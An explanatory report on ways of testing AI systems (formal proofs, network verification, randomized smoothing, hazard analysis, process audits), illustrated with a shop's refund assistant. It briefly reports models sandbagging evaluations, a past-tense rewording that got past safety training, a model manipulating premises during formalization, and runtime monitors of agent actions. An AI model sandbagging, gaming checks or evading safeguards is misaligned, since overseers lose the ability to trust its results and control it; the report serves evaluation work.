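# Layered testing of AI systems: combining theoretical analysis, process review, laboratory evaluation and real-world trials

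## What are the four ways of testing an AI system?

Testing an AI system means gathering evidence about what it does, how often it goes wrong and where people can rely on it. Testers gather this evidence in four ways: they reason about the design, review how the developers built and maintain the system, run it under controlled conditions, and watch it in real use. Aviation, medicine and nuclear energy have each long used their own mix of the four. In AI, both the mix and the vocabulary are still unsettled. The US standards agency NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August and asked the public to comment on, among other things, the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

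### The model and the system

Suppose an online shop's website has an assistant that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds of up to £50. At its core is a model, a trained computer program that turns inputs into outputs, in this case text into text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, distinguishes the model from the system, which is the model together with everything else that makes it a usable product (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The shop's system also includes a search over its policy documents (retrieval), a filter that blocks abusive replies, a connection to the payment service (a tool), and the standing instructions that the shop places before every conversation (the system prompt).

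Customers use the whole system rather than the bare model, and the same fault takes a different form in each. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), uses fabricated information as its example. A bare model may invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an assistant that can act may issue a wrong refund or falsely report that the refund has gone through. A product built on a model that leads the public rankings can still fail once the company adds its own documents and filters and customers hold conversations of many turns.

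*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) adds a level, the agent, between the model and the deployed system. An agent is the model plus its memory, tools and control loop. The deployed system is the whole assembly of agents, human operators and the organisation around them. Some behaviour arises only in the deployed system, so tests of the parts miss it.

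People disagree about how far safety is a property of the model. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the search for a model that nobody can misuse to the search for a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of this but argues that some safety measures make sense for the model itself and others for the system or its setting. The dispute matters less to testers than it seems to, because on either view a test of the model supports a claim about the model, and somebody still has to show that the result holds in a product.

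### Capabilities, tendencies and limits

A capability is what a system can do, and a tendency is what it usually does. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction in nearly the same words, but calls a tendency a "propensity". A limit is where the system fails. The shop's assistant might be able to work out refunds correctly, tend to give in to customers who complain loudly, and fail whenever a customer has paid partly by gift card.

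The distinction has a mathematical form. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from item response theory, a standard tool of educational testing. There the probability that a test-taker succeeds on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness with which success depends on the difference, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Too much of a tendency can hurt as badly as too little, so for tendencies they multiply two such curves:

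P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the system's position on a scale such as risk aversion, l and u are the limits of the range in which the system does the task well, and A scales the peak to 1. One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, with average payoffs of $10, $15 and $5. A system that is too risk-averse takes the certain $10, and one that is too risk-seeking gambles on the $500. Both get a lower average payoff than the $30 option would give, even if they can do the arithmetic.

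Across six families of language models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that tendencies estimated on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) predicted behaviour on tasks not used for the estimate, and that ability and tendency together predicted success better than either alone. Romero and colleagues report this improvement for the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, on question sets where half the questions had no answer in the accompanying passage. On many other tasks, a given tendency makes no difference. The experimenters set the tendencies by changing the system prompt, which suggests the shop could change how its assistant usually behaves by rewriting a paragraph of instructions, without changing the model.

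Each of these properties requires different evidence. One clean success can demonstrate a capability. Measuring a tendency requires a rate over cases like those the system will meet, and limits are found mostly by looking for failures. A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the model may lack the ability or may only have received a poor prompt. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) therefore separates competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). Bengio and colleagues also describe experiments in which models scored below what they could do, a pattern researchers call sandbagging.

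### The four testing modes

Theoretical analysis is reasoning about a system from its design or from a mathematical model of it. For example, an engineer at the shop might read the code between the assistant and the payment service and see that it rejects every refund above £50. If this code is the only route to the money, she can conclude, without sending the assistant any messages, that no conversation will produce a larger refund. Theoretical analysis also includes proofs, mathematical bounds and hazard analysis, a systematic search through a design for ways its parts could combine to cause harm.

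Process review examines how people developed, tested, changed and oversaw the system, not its outputs. A reviewer asks the shop who may edit the assistant's instructions, whether anyone reran the tests after the last edit, and what happened to last month's complaints. Much of this work is called auditing, but the meaning of that word varies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for technology-oriented audits and "assurance" for those combined with process audits, whereas Bengio and colleagues use "audit" for formal reviews of both organisations and systems. Readers who see that a system has passed an audit therefore need to find out what the auditors examined.

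In a laboratory evaluation, testers run the system under conditions they control. The shop's testers write 2,000 imaginary customer messages, including some from imaginary fraudsters, and send them to a copy of the assistant connected to a dummy payment service. Singapore AISI advises testers to access the system as its users would, reproduce its tools, filters and memory faithfully, and isolate the test setup from live services. Benchmarks, simulations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) are all laboratory evaluations. A study in which the shop pays fifty recruits to complain about orders they never placed is also one, because the testers choose the people and the tasks.

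In a real-world trial, testers observe the system with its actual users, tasks and surroundings. The shop might let the assistant answer one customer in fifty for a month while staff read every conversation. A more cautious version is shadow mode, in which the assistant drafts replies to live messages and the shop records the drafts, but a human answers the customer.

Tests that give the tester more control tend to be less realistic. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) describes this trade-off using two terms from research methods. Internal validity is the extent to which a tester can attribute a system's behaviour to its intended design rather than to a confounding factor, and external validity is the extent to which performance carries over beyond controlled conditions. The tester with 2,000 scripted messages can alter one word and see what changes. The shop that watches real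 customers learns what they actually ask, but when the assistant fails, the cause is harder to identify because many things may have differed.

In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) complains that her field has no consistent, comparable descriptions of its assurance techniques. She proposes a "field guide" that would list the properties each technique addresses, the skill it takes, and its cost, coverage and rigour. A rough version for the four modes follows.

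| Testing mode | Object examined | Claims it supports best | Usual blind spot | Rough cost | Is anyone exposed to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical analysis | The design, the code or a mathematical model of the system | "This cannot happen, given these assumptions" | Anything the assumptions leave out | Specialist time; modest for a simple rule, steep or prohibitive for a whole large model | No |
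| Process review | Records, procedures and the people responsible | "The developer tests changes and follows up on failures" | What the system actually does | Staff time, plus access to internal records | No |
| Laboratory evaluation | The running model or system, under chosen conditions | "It can do this" and "it fails at this rate on these inputs" | Users and situations that the testers did not think of | From hours of computing for an existing benchmark to months for a study with recruits | Seldom, if the testers isolate the system; recruits and tests of dangerous skills carry some risk |
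| Real-world trial | The system in use, with its users and surroundings | "It works here, for these people" | Rare failures, causes, and settings outside the trial | Usually the highest: weeks or months of operation under close watch | Yes, users and bystanders; in shadow mode hardly anyone |

### What makes a claim testable

A testable claim specifies the system version, the property being tested, the operating conditions (the users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which the claim is meant to hold) and the confidence required. Nobody can test the claim "this assistant is safe", because it leaves all four open, including what counts as harm. The shop could instead claim that the assistant, as configured on 1 December, makes refunds contrary to written policy in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations with customers who write in English through the website about orders less than a year old,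 and require 95% confidence in that claim. The number of conversations a tester would need depends on the statistics of rare failures.

The version of a system is easy to get wrong, because more than the model can change. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file, and about 8.5 million Windows machines failed. According to Shaw, the firm at first said, in essence, that it had validated its code in February and had released only data the night before. For AI systems, *R-BED* (2026) proposes that every piece of evidence carry a record of the model, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory, workflow, data, and control and monitoring settings in place at the time. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent whose memory persists between sessions is a different system from one week to the next, even when nobody has announced a change.

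A property's wording can lead testers to check the wrong thing. Shaw repeats a forty-year-old example of a computer-controlled chemical reactor. Under its requirements, the software had to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant process variables such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought the term meant values in the software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, and the reactor overheated. The software would have passed any test based on the programmers' interpretation. The shop's wording, "contrary to written policy", can at least be checked, but a refund can follow the policy exactly and still treat the customer badly.

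Self-driving vehicles are a useful example of how to specify operating conditions. Safety engineers assess such a vehicle for a stated road layout, speed limit and weather, whereas safety work on the most advanced general models typically concerns matters outside any one application, such as whether a model gives instructions for making bombs (McDermid, Jia and Habli, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, 2025). The shop gets results of the general kind from its supplier and has to produce results for its own operating conditions. A provider's evidence of general capability does not show whether the customer's own workflow preserves the conditions of the test (*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, 2026).

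A claim about a system should state how confident we are in it, because evidence varies in quality. Shaw suggests recording each property with its value, the credibility of that value and its source. In her example, a requirement calls for a response within 10 milliseconds 90% of the time. A benchmark gives 8 ± 2 milliseconds with high credibility, and observation gives 9 ± 5 milliseconds with low credibility. The credibility needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone can undo it. An assistant that occasionally issues a mistaken £20 refund is a nuisance, but one that gives wrong advice on drug doses at the same rate could kill someone.

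Evidence is also more likely to support narrow claims than broad ones. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that a system's behaviour is repeatable and that testers can specify its inputs. AI agents weaken all eight. They conclude that the record does not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. Where the methods are mature, however, testers can still support narrower claims, such as those about a bounded set of missions or a constraint enforced while the system runs. The review concerns military command, where adversaries manipulate the inputs, so its conclusion may be too pessimistic for a system used in a shop. Engineers combine narrow claims into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

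### The evaluation gap

The choice of testing mode has become pressing because the most common one, laboratory evaluation before release, does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap and give three reasons for it.

Many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are supposed to measure. Multiple-choice questions, for instance, often let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score.

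Even a good benchmark score may be a poor guide to how a system behaves in use. Researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Another group examined a sample of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results. This shows that such failures happen, but not how often.

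The last reason is that nobody can foresee every way a general-purpose system will fail. For example, researchers got past models' safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense, a test few people would have thought to write beforehand.

Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025. Later that year, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, described the gap as still open and recommended testing throughout a system's life. Better benchmarks should correct faulty measurement, and trials with real users can catch problems that scores don't show. Neither does much about a message that no tester has imagined and no customer has yet sent. The £50 limit in the payment code covers that message too, as long as the engineer read the code correctly and there is no other way to access the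 money.

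## What can theoretical analysis establish?

The shop's engineer read the payment code and concluded that no conversation can produce a refund above £50. She could also have this proved through formal verification. She would write the rule as a mathematical specification (every call to the payment service carries an amount of at most £50), and a program would check by logical deduction that the code obeys it for every possible input. Proofs about ordinary software are the strongest kind of theoretical analysis. Proofs about neural networks are harder and cover less, and some certificates hold only with a stated probability. Hazard analysis doesn't prove anything, but it identifies things worth testing.

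### Proofs about the software around a model

A proof about the payment code treats the model's request as an arbitrary amount x, so it does not have to describe the model. The code rejects the request if x is above 50 and passes it on otherwise. No amount above 50 therefore reaches the payment service, even if the model is badly trained or a fraudster has manipulated it. The shop can also replace the model without redoing the proof, as long as the code stays the same.

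Engineers have proved far larger programs correct. One is the seL4 kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program can reach. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme plan from the British research funding agency ARIA, Ammann points to HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Red teams in that project attacked a manned helicopter and other real systems built with seL4 and other verified components, and the components withstood the attacks. Automatic verifiers for C and Java programs compete every year, and *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth round.

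Developers of AI agents mostly use a lighter version of the idea, a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such monitoring was the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and that its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. If the shop's assistant issues ten refunds of £50 on the same order, they all pass a check that looks at one refund at a time. Blocking bad actions can also leave a task half done. If the assistant cancels an order and the monitor then stops the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. The survey reports that in one study of agents that carry out transactions, intercepting most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task.

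Proofs of this kind also need a property defined in terms of actions and amounts, such as "no refund above £50". They cannot cover "no misleading advice about returns", because whether advice misleads depends on what the model's text means. *Containment Verification* (2026), which develops such proofs for AI agents, notes that they hold for a formal model of the surrounding software, not for the running program or the hardware.

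### Verifying a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation using numbers fixed in training, called parameters, and it has no readable rules. A network verifier takes the network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range, or to find a counterexample, an input that breaks it. For an image classifier, the range might be all versions of a photograph in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most 1/255 of the brightness scale, and the condition might be that the label stays the same.

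A toy network shows how this works. It has one input x between 0 and 1 and two units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5), and its output is a − b. The goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. The simplest method carries ranges through the calculation. Since a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, it can only show that a − b is at most 1. The proof fails because the method ignores that a and b depend on the same x. A better method splits the range at 0.5, where b switches on, and keeps track of formulas as well as ranges. Up to 0.5, b is zero and the output is x, so it is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, the output is x − (x − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5. This proves the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1 without running the network on any of them.

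The best current verifiers do the same with much larger calculations. Each unit that may be either on or off can double the number of cases, so the difficulty depends heavily on the network's size and structure. The most recent comparison is *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track within the time limits. The networks differed enormously in size.

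| Network | Task | Parameters | Inputs the proof must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Recognising objects in photographs | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |
| Two vision transformers | Recognising objects in tiny images | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
| ACAS Xu (45 networks) | Advising aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 each | Ranges of five flight measurements |
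| SafeNLP | Sorting sentences, such as medical questions | 4,000 | Regions built around rewordings of a sentence |

The 138 million figure is the most likely to mislead, because only 18 of the 3,373 problems concerned that network, which is an older type of image classifier. Language models are transformers, and the transformers in the competition have only two or three layers. Their proposers deliberately kept them small so that verifiers might be able to handle them, and they label about 60% of their test images correctly. Language models commonly have billions of parameters. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, that works towards verifying large GPT-type models, but no network in the competition is close to that size.

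Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of networks that a researcher trained with methods designed to make proofs possible. One network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66.0% of all test images that the correct label would survive changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%.

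Text adds a difficulty because it has no obvious equivalent of making an image slightly brighter. The SafeNLP researchers produced rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into points in a 30-dimensional space, and found the smallest box containing those points. The verifier then checked that a small classifier gave the same answer everywhere in the box. A customer's rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the points.

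### Certificates that hold with a stated probability

For networks too large to verify, testers can accept a small, known chance of error. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), uses only a classifier's outputs, so it works on networks of any size. It builds a new classifier g from an existing one, f. To label an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each copy's pixel values, runs f on the noisy copies and returns the most common label.

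Suppose f gives label A to a noisy copy with probability at least pA, and gives any other label with probability at most pB. An attacker now shifts the image by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Whatever f is like inside, the shift cannot push the probability of A below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), or lift that of a rival above Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Label A stays ahead as long as the first of these exceeds the second, which is true for every r smaller than

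R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.326, Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.326, and R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The classifier g gives label A to every image within distance 1.16 of x, including images that no attacker has thought of yet.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.16 allows a change of about five of the 255 brightness steps in every value of a 32 × 32 colour image. In a 224 × 224 image, which has 49 times as many values, the same distance allows a change of less than one step in each value.

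The certificate is probabilistic because testers do not know pA exactly and estimate it by sampling. If f returns A on all of 688 noisy copies, they can state with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.99, since a lower value would produce such a run less than once in 1,000 times. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being false.

The certificate does not establish that label A is correct. If A is wrong, the certificate guarantees that g will repeat the mistake on every image within a distance of 1.16. A slight rotation or a change of lighting can move an image much further than that, and each new photograph needs its own certificate. The guarantee applies only to g, which is slow because it runs the network hundreds of times per image. A company that certifies g but ships f for speed has no guarantee.

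Two tools in the verification competition use another statistical method, conformal prediction, which also works on larger networks. It uses a sample of inputs to set bounds that hold for a stated share of new inputs. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, points out that such statistical guarantees depend on stated assumptions about sampling and on the system not changing after calibration. Both conditions can fail here, because fraudsters choose their inputs and the shop rewrites the system's instructions.

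### Hazard analysis

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a widely used method of hazard analysis, analysts take each action a system can perform and ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, perform it, perform it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Hazard analysis provides neither an absolute nor a probabilistic guarantee.

Asking the last two questions about the shop's refunds soon reveals a problem. The payment service pays out £40, but its confirmation arrives late. The assistant concludes that the payment has failed and tries again, so the customer receives £80. Both payments are under the limit, so the proof about the payment code still holds, but it could not have revealed this problem. The engineer can now write a test that delays the confirmation and counts the payments. There may also be a new rule to prove, that the refunds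 on one order never add up to more than its price.

For a more complicated system, it helps to map where errors can enter. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) does this for systems that plan with a world model, an internal model that predicts what will follow from an action. The map has six stages: observation, memory, prediction, planning, action and feedback. An error at any of them can lead to an unsafe decision, so an analyst who checks only how well the system predicts would leave the other five unexamined. Even a careful analyst cannot show that the list of hazards is complete, which is the main reason to treat it as a source of tests and not as evidence of safety.

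### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the program has it. Some people dismiss proofs of AI safety as mathematically impossible, usually citing this theorem.

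No checker can always tell whether a program will ever issue a refund above £50. If one could, it could also tell whether any program P that issues no refunds will finish or run for ever. We could write a new program that runs P and then refunds £60. The new program would issue a refund above £50 exactly when P finishes, so checking it would tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that in general.

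Two 2026 papers add to the impossibility results. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that, for any fixed, sound proof system, some individual cases contain more information than the system can handle, and that extra computing power does not help.

These results all concern methods that must work for every program, but the shop only needs to check one. Its engineer can write the payment code so that it is easy to verify, and a verifier can return "unknown". If the verifier is sound and the shop refuses to run any program the verifier cannot settle, the shop will reject some safe programs but will never accept an unsafe one because of a wrong verdict.

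The obstacle to verifying a single pass through a neural network is the amount of computation required, not Rice's theorem, because the pass always ends. One benchmark in the competition turns logic puzzles called 3-SAT problems into networks, so that verifying a network solves the corresponding puzzle. Nobody knows a method that solves all large 3-SAT problems efficiently, so nobody should expect a verifier to be efficient on all networks.

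### Wrong proofs and wrong specifications

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, raised two problems with proofs that the field still faces. A proof can be wrong, and even a correct proof applies to a formal description, which may differ from what it describes.

The verification competition provides recent examples of the first. The organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect answer and give 10 for a correct one, because a wrong verdict is much worse than none. They still counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. This count may miss errors, because nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance, and an error goes unnoticed unless another tool produces a counterexample. Some benchmark designers therefore plant counterexamples where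 the usual search methods would have trouble finding them.

A version of the second problem also arises in the competition. Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. As a result, an input close to the boundary can be safe according to the exact calculation but unsafe when the system runs, or the reverse.

AI-written proofs make the first problem much smaller. AI systems now write long proofs in formal languages that a proof checker such as Lean can check step by step. The checker depends on its kernel, a program small enough for people to inspect thoroughly, so readers no longer need to trust the proof's author, whether a person or an AI system. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, adds that the checker's feedback is harder for an AI system to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover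 all cases, not just those tested.

The effort needed for a proof has grown steeply with the size of the program, but Ammann expects AI tools to break that pattern. AI can also write the verifiers. Vibecheck's makers produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it came second in the competition. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track and does not appear in the organisers' list of tools with incorrect answers. A good record is still weaker evidence than a checkable proof, which the organisers eventually aim to require whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

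None of this helps if the specification is wrong. Tan distinguishes between whether a verifier is sound and whether the formal statement it checks captures the requirement. He notes that an engineer's approval of the statement is a recorded decision, not a proof that it does. In his own trial, an AI system wrote a program that generates the shape of part of an aircraft wing, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. This established that the geometry was correct as the checks defined it, but not that the part was strong enough. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but the evidence that the calculation was precise enough fell short of a standard set beforehand, so the decision went to an engineer.

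Using AI to do the translation reintroduces the problem at another step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that when language models translate ordinary language into formal statements, the results are usually well formed but often do not mean the same thing as the original. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) examined two models on 303 reasoning problems. Another language model, acting as judge, missed a case in which the model it was judging had manipulated a premise. The numbers are too small to show how often this happens, but a checker can only confirm that a conclusion follows from the premises, and cannot tell whether those premises match what the customer or the shop wanted.

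The shop could make this mistake without any AI. Suppose the specification covers every refund that goes through a function called "refund", but a programmer has added a second function, "goodwill_credit", that also pays out money. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover payments made through the second function, so a customer could still receive £500.

### The debate over Guaranteed Safe AI

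*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes the most ambitious plan for using proofs, a family of approaches called Guaranteed Safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. (People use this model to check the system, whereas Yu writes about models that a system uses to plan.) A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as an upper limit on how much the system can increase the chance of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

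The main argument for the approach is that a proof covers every case its model describes, including inputs that no tester would think to try. The approach also lets people use an AI system they do not trust, since it can propose a plan or a program together with a proof, and they can accept only what the checker passes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this kind of safety by design as a research area and suggests where it might work. A physicist who has found a way to steer a rocket can usually write it as a program that others can verify, but she could not write down how she recognises her mother. AI systems might also turn what they have learned into verified code, where that knowledge can be written as a program.

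*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay, sets out the objections at length. Its central example is the Perseverance rover. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the rover on Mars in 2021, but the guarantee covered only bugs in that software, not the success of the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis the essay cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure, so perfect software would still leave the other 80%.

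The essay also argues that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effect on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. No one would have the data to start such a simulation of a body, either. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point about biology. The speaker welcomes verified software but says it does not replace work on the safety of AI itself, partly because developers who built only verified software could not compete with those building generally capable systems.

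A commenter on the essay replied that the proposals it criticizes do not require proof that arbitrary DNA is harmless. They include narrower guarantees, such as a synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, or a computer that provably cannot be used without the right credentials. Defenders of the approach respond similarly to objections based on Rice's theorem and on complexity in general, arguing that engineers can design a system so that its important properties are provable.

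I think the dispute turns on which direction the harm comes from.

Proving that a program withstands every attack of a stated kind is laborious but feasible, because the specification only has to describe that program. To prove that a program will not damage anything else, someone has to describe everything it might damage, including the undiscovered faults of other people's computers. The synthesis machine is an intermediate case. It is feasible to prove that it cannot make the pathogens on a list, but the proof would not cover any pathogen that the specification leaves out.

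Most of what people have built since 2024 is on the feasible side. That year, ARIA's programme aimed to demonstrate AI systems working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified gatekeepers. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would train specialised AI systems, because general models had improved faster than expected. It later moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann's plan of May 2026 describes international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, and ARIA named a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems as its leading candidate for a demonstration.

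Work on world models is at an earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that people can analyse formally, and cites work in which researchers could measure the error that a simplified model introduces. Being able to measure this error is an advance, but the measurement holds only for the environment in which it was made.

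The essay predicted that major help from AI would come only with superintelligence, if at all. Help with writing proofs, which the essay already expected AI to improve, has come quickly. But the essay saw the real difficulty in modelling the world and stating what counts as harm, and the evidence of unfaithful translation suggests that it has been largely right about this so far. Ammann expects that as proofs become easy to produce, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is spending part of its money on ways for people to examine them.

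The essay's last objection was that customers cannot tell whether a proof applies to the system they are connected to. Ammann also treats this as an open problem, and says that cryptographic proofs and secure hardware might solve it but need more work. For now, a shop that buys a verified payment component has to check the supplier's records to see which version the proof covers, and its own records to see whether it is running that version.

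## What can a review of the development process establish?

A process review can establish whether other evidence about a system deserves trust. It is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, though many people want it for that purpose. Reviewers work mainly from interviews and records, such as those that show which version of the system a proof covers, and they may never send the shop's assistant a message.

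### What a reviewer examines

Suppose a customer complained in October that the shop's AI assistant had refused her a refund she was owed. The reviewer picks this complaint from the file and finds out who read it, how soon, and whether anyone looked for the cause. If the cause was an old returns policy among the documents the assistant searches, the data records should show who added the document and when someone last checked it. If a programmer then rewrote the system prompt, the change log should show the date, the programmer's name and the tests rerun afterwards. The reviewer also picks a change from the log and looks for the reason behind it.

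The review should also cover the tests. A good score is weaker evidence if someone whose bonus depends on the launch chose the test messages or could lower the pass mark after seeing the results. The reviewer therefore asks who wrote the tests and who could edit them, and requests a list of every run, including any that the final report left out.

Staffing and authority are harder to document. A company can appoint a safety officer who has no time to read the logs, or give her the right to stop a release and then overrule her. The best evidence that she has this authority is a release she stopped. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US defence department, builds approval gates into development, so that a project needs someone's consent to continue.

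They also warn against separating safety and security work too strictly. A safety board may confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realising that a doctored sensor input could make it move dangerously, while security testers look only for familiar software weaknesses. Both groups may then approve the robot even though neither has checked whether an attack could cause dangerous movement.

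### Standards, claims and test results

A process review can check whether a developer conforms to a management standard, whether its statements about itself are true, or whether its test results are sound.

The best-known management standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, division of responsibilities, risk assessments and arrangements for correcting mistakes. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets them. Because the requirements concern management, they include no maximum rate of mistaken refunds, and a shop with good documentation could be certified even if its assistant performed badly. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* lists the standard among guidance meant mainly for organisations' internal use.

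To check a developer's claims, a reviewer needs evidence beyond the developer's announcements. If the developer says outside experts tested its model before release, the reviewer can look for the contract and the dates, read the experts' report and speak to them. A true claim can still be weak, since a developer that promises to test "regularly" could keep that promise by testing once a year. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to verify a developer's claims and also to judge its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

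A review of test results is narrower and more useful to other testers. The reviewer takes a published figure, such as three mistaken refunds in 2,000 conversations, and traces it back through the scoring and the raw transcripts to the questions and the version of the system that answered them. She can do this even if the developer has no certificate and has published no promises. She may find that the figure is sound even though the assistant performs badly.

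### From good process to good product

Buyers usually hope to infer from a supplier's careful process that its systems are probably good. Careful work surely helps, but it is hard to say how much. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* takes it as a widely accepted premise that processes shape how systems behave, and leaves proof of a causal link to long studies across many fields.

Littlewood and Strigini showed how little the inference yields even when a developer's record is perfect. Suppose a developer has completed n projects with the same process, and all of them succeeded. An assessor who knows nothing else about the process might treat every success rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance that n projects all succeed is pⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, this comes to 1/(n + 1). By the same calculation, the chance that n + 1 projects all succeed is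 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next project succeeds, given that the previous n did:

P(next project succeeds) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten successes in ten projects, the estimated probability that the next project succeeds is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. To lower that to 1%, the developer would need 98 successes in a row. An assessor who already thinks well of the process will estimate a lower chance of failure, but her extra confidence comes from her opinion, not from the ten projects.

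A supplier that replaces its model every few months never finds out how the old one would have performed over five years, so some of its ten successes may be failures that had not yet come to light when the model was replaced.

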